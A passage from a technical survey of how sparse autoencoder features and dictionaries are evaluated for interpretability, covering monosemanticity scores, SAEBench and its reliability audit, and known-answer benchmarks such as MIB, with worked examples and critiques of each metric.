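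$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here *a_n* is the feature's activation on image *n*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *s_nm* is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images *n* and *m*. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly.

Suppose two pictures of parrots activate a feature at 1, a picture of a ruler activates it at 0.5, and all other images leave it at zero. The parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler picture. The weights for the three pairs are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the score is (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.45. If the ruler's activation were only 0.1, the score would be 0.68. The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* prints the formula without the sum of weights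 in the denominator. With that version, any feature that fires on few images would score close to zero.

Pach and colleagues checked MS against human judgement with 1,000 questions and 71 participants. Each question showed two sets of images that strongly activate two different units, and three people each chose the set that seemed more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with MS 82.8 percent of the time, on the assumption that score differences are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Agreement was 56.6 percent, little better than chance, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 100 percent for differences above 0.8. MS can separate very good features from very bad ones, but a small difference in score is weak evidence that one feature is better than another. Participants saw only strongly activating images, so the study did not test how well MS handles weak activations.

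In the image model CLIP, the best neuron in each tested layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE. Much of this gap could come from the formula. An SAE feature is zero on most images, so those images carry no weight in its score. A neuron usually varies around some middle value, so nearly every image counts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show parrots, and a neuron has a rescaled activation of 1 on those and 0.5 on all the others. Only parrots activate it strongly, but pairs of parrot images carry just 0.035 percent of the total weight. The neuron's score is therefore almost exactly the average similarity between all the images in the collection.

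Comparisons between SAEs avoid most of this problem, but the best score is a poor summary of a dictionary. A feature that fires on only two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1, and a wide dictionary is more likely to contain one. In the widest SAEs, which were 64 times as wide as the layer, the best feature scored 1.00 in every layer tested. Scores across all features rose until the SAE was four times as wide as the layer, then fell.

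### How the encoder inflates the score

The MS of a feature also depends on which encoder supplies the similarities. Some encoders place all their vectors in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated images have similar vectors. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average cosine similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. A feature that fired on random images would therefore score about 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. The scores of real features followed the same order across the three encoders.

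Reporting this baseline *b* next to every score would make the problem visible. A researcher could also rescale the score as (MS − *b*)/(1 − *b*). A score of 0.60 would become 0.17 with CLIP and 0.57 with DINOv3. Rescaling corrects for the baseline, but encoders also differ in which images they treat as similar. An encoder that mainly represents objects may place a zebra and a striped shirt far apart, and a clean feature for stripes would get a low score.

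Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. From the trained SAEs to these baselines, the average MS barely changed on birds or everyday scenes, and the average FMS barely changed on birds but fell on the scenes. Their own matching score and TAPAScore fell clearly on both. Neither MS nor FMS was designed to be averaged over a whole dictionary, so this is weaker evidence against using them on single features. But a claim that one SAE has a higher average than another should at least come with the average for an untrained SAE.

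### Overlap between sets of active features

Filus and Pokuciński's alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, needs neither labels nor an outside encoder. It describes each image by the set of SAE features that fire on it above a threshold, which for each feature is its average activation on the training data. For two images with sets *B*₁ and *B*₂, the similarity is

$$T = \frac{|B_1 \cap B_2|}{|B_1 \cap B_2| + \alpha\,|B_1 \setminus B_2| + \beta\,|B_2 \setminus B_1|}$$

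The numerator counts the features that the two images share, and the other terms count those that only one has. The researchers set *α* and *β* to 1, so *T* is the number of shared features divided by the number that at least one image has. If one image activates features {1, 2, 3, 4} and another {1, 2, 3, 5}, they share three of five features, and *T* is 0.6. A feature's score is the average of *T* over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

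The scores are highly repeatable. In ten runs on one dictionary, the average stayed at 0.084 even when the researchers sampled as few as 50 pairs per feature. To check validity, they computed the rank correlation with MS across the features of 18 SAEs for each of three models:

| Model | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CLIP | 0.22 | 0.90 |

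For DINOv3, 16 of the 18 correlations were above 0.75. But the agreement is not fully independent evidence, because the researchers used each model as its own encoder for MS, and the SAE rebuilds that model's vectors from the active features. Two images that share many active features will therefore tend to have similar vectors. The paper shows example images for some features but does not compare the score with human ratings.

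The score assumes that a feature with one meaning fires in similar contexts. A feature for bird wings fits this assumption well, because wings usually appear with beaks and feathers, but a feature for "red" does not. Suppose "red" fires on images of an apple, a fire engine and a sunset, and each image also activates three features that the other two don't. Each pair of images then shares one of its seven active features, so "red" scores 1/7, or about 0.14.

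A polysemantic feature that fires equally often on parrots and rulers can score well above "red". If two parrot images have an overlap of 0.6, as do two ruler images, while a parrot and a ruler share only the feature itself, about half of the pairs score 0.6 and half score 0.14, which gives an average of 0.37. Filus and Pokuciński recommend the score especially for natural images, where concepts tend to occur in consistent surroundings, but natural images also contain colours, textures and shapes that appear almost anywhere.

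Sparsity affects the score too. The feature being scored belongs to both sets by definition, so the overlap is never zero. If ten features per image pass the threshold, two images that share no other feature have an overlap of 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 features, the overlap is 1/127, or about 0.008. TopK SAEs with ten active features scored much higher than those with 32 or 64, and this higher minimum could explain some of the difference.

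In a more practical test, the researchers trained a classifier on the features and deleted the feature that mattered most for recognising a class of image. Accuracy on that class fell more in SAEs with higher average Tversky scores. Across the 18 SAEs for each model, the correlations were between 0.72 and 0.84 for Tversky scores and between 0.72 and 0.88 for MS. But sparser SAEs tended to show larger drops in accuracy, and they also have a higher minimum Tversky score, so sparsity may explain part of the correlation here too.

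### Finding the intruder

For text, a judge can recognise a pattern without describing it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, regard a feature as interpretable if a person can understand it well enough to tell text that activates it from text that doesn't. Their judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature with strengths in the same tenth of its activation range, and the fifth is an intruder that activates other features but not this one. The active tokens are marked in the four passages, and random tokens are marked in the intruder. The score is how often the judge finds the intruder, and guessing gives 20 percent.

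The researchers did the task themselves for 56 features from SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the researchers' scores, although they made the features look somewhat less interpretable. Scores from two people who rated a smaller set had a correlation of 0.87. The choice of judge matters, since Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27 percent of the time.

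Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing the language model judge with a small encoder, which costs less to run. The encoder measures whether a new passage lies closer to activating or non-activating examples. Its scores correlated with human intruder scores at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the encoder responds to the whole passage and gives too little weight to the marked tokens.

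A polysemantic feature can do well on the intruder task. Take the feature that fires equally on Korean text and academic citations, and suppose that the intruder is a recipe. With two Korean passages and two citations, the recipe is the only passage without a partner. With three of one kind and one of the other, a judge has to choose between two odd passages and is right half the time. With four of a kind, the task is easy. These cases occur with probabilities of 3/8, 1/2 and 1/8, so a perfect judge would score

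$$\frac{3}{8} \cdot 1 + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{8} \cdot 1 = 0.75$$

That is above the human average for real features. If the two meanings occurred at different strengths, the feature could score 1, because each set of passages comes from a single strength.

In a variant of the task that can reveal such differences, all five passages activate the feature, but the intruder comes from a different part of its activation range. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51 percent of the time. When the strengths were reversed, it found the intruder about 13 percent of the time, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features cannot be both monosemantic and simply on or off. A weak activation may mean a milder case of the same concept, so the result does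 not show that the features have more than one meaning.

The marks may also reveal the intruder. Some features fire on several neighbouring tokens, while randomly chosen tokens are usually scattered. Chen found that a similar difference made fuzzing tests easy to pass. The same control, matching the patterns of marks, would be useful here.

### Measuring sensitivity with generated text

Most of these scores say little about sensitivity, because they start from inputs on which the feature fires. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test it for thousands of features in four steps:

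1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the feature, ten of them with the strongest activations and five from a sample weighted towards stronger ones.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1 mini and have it write ten similar passages, without giving it a description.
3. Run the new passages through the model and the SAE.
4. Report the share that activate the feature.

In preliminary tests, adding an automated description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think the descriptions were sometimes too general.

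They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but some that looked interpretable did not. Of 1,347 features with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Ten passages per feature give only a rough estimate, but chance cannot explain all of these low scores. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.85, about 13 would score 0.5 or less, and practically none would score 0.2 or less. The correlation between sensitivity and the automated score was only 0.24, so a good automated score cannot replace a sensitivity test.

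A failure could also mean that GPT-4.1 mini had written unsuitable text. To check, annotators compared new passages with a feature's activating examples without knowing where the new passages came from. They rated 79 percent of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of passages that did activate it. So the generated text was usually a fair test of the concept as people see it. A feature might still respond to something narrower that annotators do not notice, such as "the" in one of the many contexts for which large dictionaries have separate features.

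Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The trend also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce the problems of scaling. One likely cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one.

These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. This removed 51 percent of features in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79 percent in those with a million. The comparison therefore mainly covers common features that need little context. The test also does not detect polysemanticity. If a feature's examples include both Korean text and citations, GPT-4.1 mini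 can write more of both, and the feature can score 1.

### The choices that remain

Each score removes one source of human or model judgement, but still depends on choices that researchers make beforehand.

| Score | What it does without | What researchers still choose |
|---|---|---|
| FMS | descriptions and a judge | the labelled concepts, their breadth and the texts that lack them |
| Jensen-Shannon | descriptions and a judge | the list of classes and how to estimate the distributions |
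| TAPAScore | descriptions and reliance on correlation alone | the labelled attributes, the edits and the threshold for firing |
| MS | descriptions and labels | the encoder and the collection of images |
| Tversky | descriptions, labels and an outside encoder | the threshold for firing and the images |
| Intruder detection | descriptions and labels | the judge and the source of intruders |
| Generated text | descriptions and labels | the text generator, the examples and which features to exclude |

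Scores depend on the threshold above which a feature counts as firing. Klotz and colleagues set it at zero, while Filus and Pokuciński use each feature's average activation. For the Arabic-script feature described earlier, raising the threshold from zero to 5 increases specificity from 81 to 98 percent and can only lower sensitivity. Two papers could therefore report different results for the same feature even if they agree on what it does.

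None of these scores measures how a feature affects the model's later computation. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* defines monosemanticity causally, so under its definition a feature could get a perfect result on every score in the table and still not be monosemantic.

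## Ranking whole dictionaries

The scores described so far apply to one feature at a time. To compare two dictionaries, a researcher has to combine thousands of feature scores, deciding which features to include and how much weight to give each. A dictionary also has properties that no single feature has, such as whether it leaves out a concept or contains the same one twice.

### Five criteria for a dictionary

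Zhang and Wang start from what people use a dictionary for. Someone who wants to explain a model's output lists the active features and how much each contributed. The list is easiest to read if every feature stands for one concept and every concept has one feature. From this ideal they derive five criteria:

- Non-redundancy: no two features stand for the same concept.
- Completeness: every concept has a feature.
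- Monosemanticity: no feature stands for several concepts.
- No dead units: every feature fires on something.
- Sparsity: only a few features fire on any one input, because nobody can read an explanation with a thousand terms.

A dictionary can cover every concept, give each feature a single meaning, and avoid dead or duplicate features only if it has exactly as many features as the model has concepts. Suppose a model uses 1,000 concepts. A dictionary of 800 features has to leave out some concepts or let some features stand for more than one. In a dictionary of 1,200 monosemantic features, at least 200 must be dead or duplicate others. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, so real dictionaries probably all fail at least one of these criteria. Their ranking then depends on which failures matter most to the user.

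Three of the criteria have simple proxies: completeness has reconstruction error, dead units have the share of features that almost never fire, and sparsity has L0. Reconstruction error is the least direct of the three, because an SAE that merges concepts can still reconstruct activations well.

The criteria can also conflict. Across 246 publicly released SAEs, Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of −0.66 between reconstruction quality and automated scores, and −0.88 among the smallest dictionaries, which have 4,096 features. Sparsity probably explains much of this, since letting more features fire improves reconstruction but tends to make each one harder to describe.

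### Equal weights and dominance weights

Monosemanticity is a property of single features, so a score for a whole dictionary has to be some kind of average. Most studies draw features at random and weight them equally, even though models use features very unevenly. In more than 600 SAEs with about 4,000 to 130,000 features each, the ten features that fired most often made up a median of 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input.

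Zhang and Wang measure this with a quantity called dominance, which is a feature's share of the total activation on one input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three features fire on an input with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A feature's mean dominance, written ρ̄, is the average of this share over all inputs, including those where the feature does not fire, so it is high only for features that fire often, strongly or both.

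If *s_i* is the interpretability score of feature *i*, the two ways of averaging *N* features are

$$S_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i, \qquad S_{\text{dominance}} = \frac{\sum_i \bar\rho_i\, s_i}{\sum_i \bar\rho_i}$$

They can rank the same two dictionaries in opposite orders. Suppose each dictionary has ten features, and one of them accounts for 40 percent of the activation:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
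|---|---|---|
| score of the dominant feature | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| score of each of the other nine | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| average with equal weights | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| average with dominance weights | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Dictionary A is better for browsing features at random, but Dictionary B is better for explaining particular outputs, because the dominant feature will appear in many of those explanations.

Dominance weights also make the average noisier. In this example, one feature carries 40 percent of the weight, so random errors in the scores affect the result about as much as in an equally weighted average of five features.

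A reversal this large is unlikely in most real dictionaries. If ten features with 7.8 percent of the activation scored 10 points lower than all the others, they would reduce the weighted average by only about 0.8 points, though that could still decide a close comparison.

Dominance measures a feature's activation, not its influence. Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but a strong activation may have little effect on later layers. They acknowledge elsewhere that a feature's causal role depends on how those layers use it.

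### How DAME scores features

Zhang and Wang built dominance into a new automated test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). It has five steps:

1. Sort the features by mean dominance, split them into quarters and draw 20 from each.
2. Show a language model the 20 passages that activate a feature most, without the activation strengths, and have it write a description of at most 15 words.
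3. Sort other passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and form a high, a middle and a low group.
4. Give a judge the description and one passage from each group, and have it rank the three by how strongly the feature should fire.
5. Ask 20 such questions per feature and report how often the judge gets the whole order right.

Guessing would be right one time in six. Every question covers the feature's activation range, so features that fire rarely or constantly get the same form of test. To see whether the ranking task helps, Zhang and Wang took 80 artificial features and compared the correct description of each with one that swapped its high and middle activations. DAME gave the correct description a better score for all 80. Scores based on whether a feature fires at all gave it a better score for at most 22, because both descriptions predict that the feature fires in the same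 places.

A drawback of the ranking task is that it assumes a feature fires more strongly the better a passage fits its concept. A feature that fired equally strongly on all Arabic script would be perfectly monosemantic, but the judge would have no basis for ranking three Arabic passages and would score about 17 percent. The descriptions also averaged about 23 words, exceeding the word limit meant to discourage listing several concepts.

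DAME also leaves out rare features. It tests a feature only if at least 80 passages activate it, and the paper's usual sample has 1,600 passages of 16 tokens each. All tested features, even those in the least dominant quarter, therefore fire in at least 5 percent of passages.

### Dominant features score slightly worse

The judge ranked all three passages correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1 percent for the rest. The gap is small, but the most dominant quarter scored lower in 65 percent of the SAEs, which would almost never happen by chance across so many. The original judge was Mistral 7B, a small model by current standards, but the average gap persisted when the researchers used the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as explainer and judge on six SAEs. It also persisted when they compared features that fire equally often.

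The pattern did not hold in one set of SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, where dominant features scored 2.7 points higher than the rest. Across all models, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang suspect that too many features were active in these two designs for any to dominate. The median Gated SAE had 1,383 active features per input, more than the number of dimensions in the activations it was reconstructing.

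Artificial data support this explanation. The researchers generated activations from 128 known concepts without using a language model, trained 105 SAEs on them, and checked how much better each feature matched its best concept than its second-best. Dominant features matched a single concept less cleanly in 71 of the SAEs, including all 15 with the JumpReLU design, which had a more suitable number of active features in this experiment.

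Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a feature in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

They compare directions because the usual loss already discourages two features from firing on the same inputs, since one feature could replace both with a smaller penalty. But the loss doesn't stop two features that fire at different times from having nearly the same direction. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, for example, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they fired 316 and 57 times and fired together only 7 times, yet their directions have a similarity of 0.74. When the researchers added each direction to the model's activations, the score of the next token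 "aim" rose by 0.56 for one and 0.61 for the other.

Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. Both features look monosemantic when judged by the text that activates them. But someone who used them to explain two outputs would list an article for one and a possessive for the other, and could miss that the two features do much the same thing.

### Predicting monosemanticity from training metrics

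Tests such as DAME require many calls to a language model, while reconstruction error, L0 and the share of dead features are available during training with almost no extra computation. Zhang and Wang combined these three numbers into one ranking and compared it with the DAME ranking. The rank correlation was 0.71 for the most dominant quarter of features but only 0.36 for all features.

That may be enough to discard poor training runs early but not to choose the best configuration, because the lists of the ten best had only one or two in common. The paper's p-value for the 0.36 correlation implies that it compared about 50 configurations, so two random lists of ten would also share about two.

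### The tests in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight measures in one suite and ran them on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. SAEBench has since become the usual way to compare SAEs. Its five main tests of features are:

- Sparse probing measures whether a few features can identify a labelled concept. For each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the language of a text, the researchers find the features whose average activation differs most between the two groups of texts. They train a simple classifier on the best one, two or five of these and report its accuracy.
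- RAVEL measures whether editing features changes one fact and leaves others alone. The researchers copy selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The researchers set the features most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. If its accuracy rises from 70 to 75 percent, and a classifier trained on unbiased data reaches 90 percent, the edit has closed a quarter of the gap and the score is 0.25.
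- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as professions. The researchers set the features that matter most for one class to zero. If accuracy falls by 10 points for that class and by an average of 2 points for the others, the score is 0.08.
- Automated interpretation is a detection test. GPT-4o mini describes 1,000 randomly chosen features and predicts which of 14 passages activate each one.

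The other three measure reconstruction, absorption, and whether suppressing features can remove dangerous knowledge of biology from a model. Simpler methods do better than SAEs on several of these tasks, but Karvonen and colleagues kept those tasks so that the suite would cover a wide range of criteria.

In automated interpretation, ten of the 14 passages are random. If none of those ten activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71 percent of the time, so a typical score of 0.84 is only 0.13 above that baseline.

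A high RAVEL score may also reflect how well an SAE reconstructs activations and have little to do with how well it separates concepts. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.97 between SAEs' RAVEL scores and their reconstruction quality, compared with 0.77 for TPP. Editing an SAE's features cannot change a fact correctly if the SAE fails to reconstruct the activations that carry that fact.

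No design scored best on every test. Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, at least at the usual levels of sparsity, but they reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. Larger dictionaries generally had better reconstruction and automated scores, but in most designs they did worse on absorption and SCR. The best L0 also differed from test to test.

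Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the results into one number. The scores differ in scale and noise, and users have different priorities, so any set of weights would be arbitrary. They also recommend training each design at several levels of sparsity. Otherwise, a new design may appear better only because it had a more favourable L0.

### Repeating a test with new random seeds

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote SAEBench, audited the reliability of the five tests and of sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin repeated the tests on a single SAE, compared their scores with known answers in artificial data, and tracked the scores of SAEs during training.

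In the repetition experiment, Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, changing only the random seed. The seed affects, for example, which features a test samples. Since the SAE stayed the same, all of the variation in the scores came from the test.

| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
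| automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs must be, with one run each, before noise in the test becomes an unlikely explanation. If *s* is the standard deviation, the threshold at the usual 95 percent level is

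$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The threshold includes a factor of √2 because both scores are noisy. The 2.78 would be 1.96 if the standard deviation were known exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it. For automated interpretation, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.004, or about 0.016. If one SAE scores 0.839 and another 0.850, the difference could easily be noise, but if the other scores 0.860, it probably is not.

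Individual features' automated scores change a great deal from run to run, but an average over 1,000 features is much steadier. By contrast, the threshold for telling two SAEs apart from one run of TPP at 50 features is nearly as large as the score itself, so a second SAE would have to score almost twice as high to be identified as better.

Repeating the test helps. With *n* runs per SAE, the threshold becomes

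$$|\Delta|^*_n = t_{2n-2} \cdot s \cdot \sqrt{2/n}$$

where *t* is the critical value of Student's *t* distribution with 2*n* − 2 degrees of freedom. For three runs this gives about 2.3*s*, or 0.009 for automated interpretation. The paper prints 1.6*s*, which does not follow from its formula and would make the comparison look more precise than it is.

The threshold accounts only for noise in the test. If one Gated SAE beats one TopK SAE by 0.03 on automated interpretation, that Gated SAE probably does score higher. But Gated SAEs may not score higher in general, because retraining both designs from new random starts could reverse the result. The noise also varied up to about twofold between the four SAEs for which Chanin repeated the tests, so a careful comparison would estimate *s* for the SAEs being compared.

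### Checking scores against known concepts

A test can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked for this using SynthSAEBench, a source of artificial activations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had released earlier in 2026. It builds them from 16,384 known directions, each representing one concept. Some concepts are much rarer than others, and many can occur only with a broader one, much as the word "short" always comes with an initial S.

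Two measures show how well an SAE has recovered the known concepts. One is the ground-truth mean correlation coefficient (GT-MCC), which compares the directions of features and concepts. It pairs each feature with a different concept so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then averages their cosine similarities. If an SAE had three features with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to their concepts, its GT-MCC would be 0.7.

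GT-F1 matches each feature to the concept whose presence correlates best with the feature's activity, then computes F1 from the specificity and sensitivity of the feature's firing. Suppose a feature fires on ten inputs, six of which contain its concept, and the concept occurs in eight inputs altogether. Specificity is 6/10, or 0.6, and sensitivity is 6/8, or 0.75, so F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75/1.35, or 0.67.

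A feature that has exactly the right direction but fires far too often scores well on GT-MCC and badly on GT-F1. As L0 rose, GT-F1 fell in most designs, while GT-MCC stayed high or increased. So even when researchers know all the correct concepts, the best dictionary depends on whether they care more about its directions or about when its features fire. If monosemanticity is defined by specificity and sensitivity, GT-F1 is more relevant.

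Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 features, and built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. The table gives each test's rank correlation with GT-MCC. For sparse probing, the number of features is how many the classifier may use. For TPP and SCR, it is how many the researcher sets to zero.

| Test | Number of features | Rank correlation with GT-MCC |
|---|---|---|
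| sparse probing, single concepts | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| TPP | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
| SCR | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked GT-MCC reasonably well, but with 16 features it could hardly separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single concepts, while GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing tracked GT-F1 much less well, with a correlation of −0.22 at 16 features. Chanin counted a test as successful if it followed either measure, which is lenient if you mainly care about when features fire.

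At its standard setting of ten features, TPP did not correlate with GT-MCC. It correlated better on concepts too rare for an SAE of this size to have learned, where Chanin had expected no correlation.

Chanin tested SCR on a perfect dictionary made from the true directions, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it did with ten features, a setting where SCR otherwise looks sound. With 500 features, better SAEs tended to score worse. When concepts occurred more often in the data, the correlation between SAE quality and score at ten features fell to −0.10, although that figure comes from only five SAEs.

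This approach cannot validate automated interpretation, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model. To test these metrics, Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma 2 2B SAE among its features, so that each feature fired at the usual times but wrote the wrong vector. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The automated interpretation score stayed at 0.79 and the sparse probing score hardly changed, so both depend only on when features fire. An SAE in which the usual number of features fired, but at random, still scored 0.69 on automated interpretation, close to the 0.71 of a judge that always answers "no".

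### Following scores during training

Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 checkpoints. Most scores rose during training. But TPP fell for all four SAEs whenever the test zeroed 50 or more features, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting of ten features.

Chanin takes a falling score as a clear sign of a bad test, since it would imply that more training makes an SAE worse. This argument is not conclusive on its own, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had shown in *Sparse but Wrong* that training can lead an SAE away from the correct dictionary when too few features are allowed to fire. A falling score would then be correct. But SCR and TPP also gave poor results on artificial data, where the correct dictionary is known, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both.

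This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP are two of the five tests on which they did best in SAEBench. It does not affect their lead on the other three (absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL), although the audit did not cover absorption. Their SCR result may still be informative, because Karvonen and colleagues mainly report SCR for 20 features, where it correlated positively with GT-MCC.

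### Telling similar dictionaries apart

Most new designs change only one detail of an existing one, so a useful benchmark has to detect small improvements. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, each from three random starts, and split the variance in each of 34 scores into differences between variants, between random starts and between checkpoints of the same run. If a score were pure noise, the variants' share would exceed 20 percent less than one time in a thousand.

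Only seven of the 34 scores passed this mark. Four were basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of live features. The other three were RAVEL and sae-probes with one and with five features. RAVEL follows reconstruction closely, so sae-probes was the only test that added much independent information. Even for sae-probes, the choice of variant explained only about a quarter of the variance. For automated interpretation it explained 16 percent, which Chanin treats as weak evidence of a difference.

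With SCR at its standard setting, a different variant came first for each random start. This would happen 38 percent of the time if the winners were chosen at random, so the result mainly shows how little we can learn from a single run.

A low share could mean that the test is insensitive or that the four variants are about equally good. The variants ranked in the same order on reconstruction error from every random start, but a small advantage in reconstruction may not make the features any clearer. Either way, if a researcher trained each variant only once, the winner would depend mostly on chance.

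Larger differences between SAEs are easier to detect. Among the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, the rankings from different tests had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 among the four similar variants. These averages are rough, because each ranking contains only four SAEs and many of the scores are versions of the same test. Even sparse probing with one feature and with ten ranked the similar variants in partly opposite orders (correlation −0.4).

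## Judging interpretability by known answers and practical use

Benchmarks such as SAEBench mostly compare sparse autoencoders with one another, so an autoencoder can rank first without describing the model accurately or being useful. Some researchers prefer to test interpretability methods on problems with known answers, or to check whether they beat simpler methods on a practical task.

### The case for tests that a method can fail

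Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 series of posts that evaluation is the central problem of interpretability research. Researchers have no correct interpretation of a network to compare their results against, so they often judge the results by whether they seem to make sense. In Casper's view, this treats hypotheses as conclusions. He gave the quick ratings of neurons in the SoLU study as one example. He also worried that such ratings steer research towards methods that explain simple mechanisms, because people recognise those most easily.

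He proposed judging an interpretation by what someone can do with it, such as finding inputs that make the network fail or changing its behaviour. If a researcher thinks a neuron detects dogs, seeing it fire on photographs of dogs is weak support. A better test is to predict that removing the neuron will make the network worse at recognising dogs but not cats, because that prediction could easily turn out false. Casper and others also planted hidden triggers in an image classifier and measured how often nine methods helped people pick the right trigger from a list. Even with the better methods, people picked correctly less than half the time on average.

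A related argument is that interpretability has no standard test of whether somebody understands a network. In most of machine learning, a standard test quickly shows whether an idea works, so researchers can use loose methods and still make progress. An experiment with neuroscience's standard tools illustrates the risk of lacking one. Researchers applied the tools to a 1970s microprocessor whose design they knew completely, and got plausible results that missed how the chip works.

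Known answers are hard to get. Researchers can't be sure which algorithm a network has learned through ordinary training. They can force a network to learn a particular algorithm, but that network may lack whatever makes ordinary networks hard to interpret.

A benchmark can also reward prediction without understanding, although anyone who only wants to predict a network's output can run the network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the example of a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine Spanish article "el". In the model's training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. "The neuron detects doctors" and "the neuron detects men" therefore predict its activity equally well, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. A test needs examples of female doctors or of men in other jobs to distinguish these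 explanations.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to score interpretability methods against each other. It covers four main tasks: identifying who receives an object in a sentence, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus a small network with a planted mechanism. Researchers can submit methods to two public leaderboards, which score them on private test data.

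In both of the benchmark's tracks, the researchers run the model on one input, replace some of its activations with those from a second input, and see how the output changes.

The circuit track tests whether a method can find the components and connections that a model uses for a task, which together are called a circuit. If *m* measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, the faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

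$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

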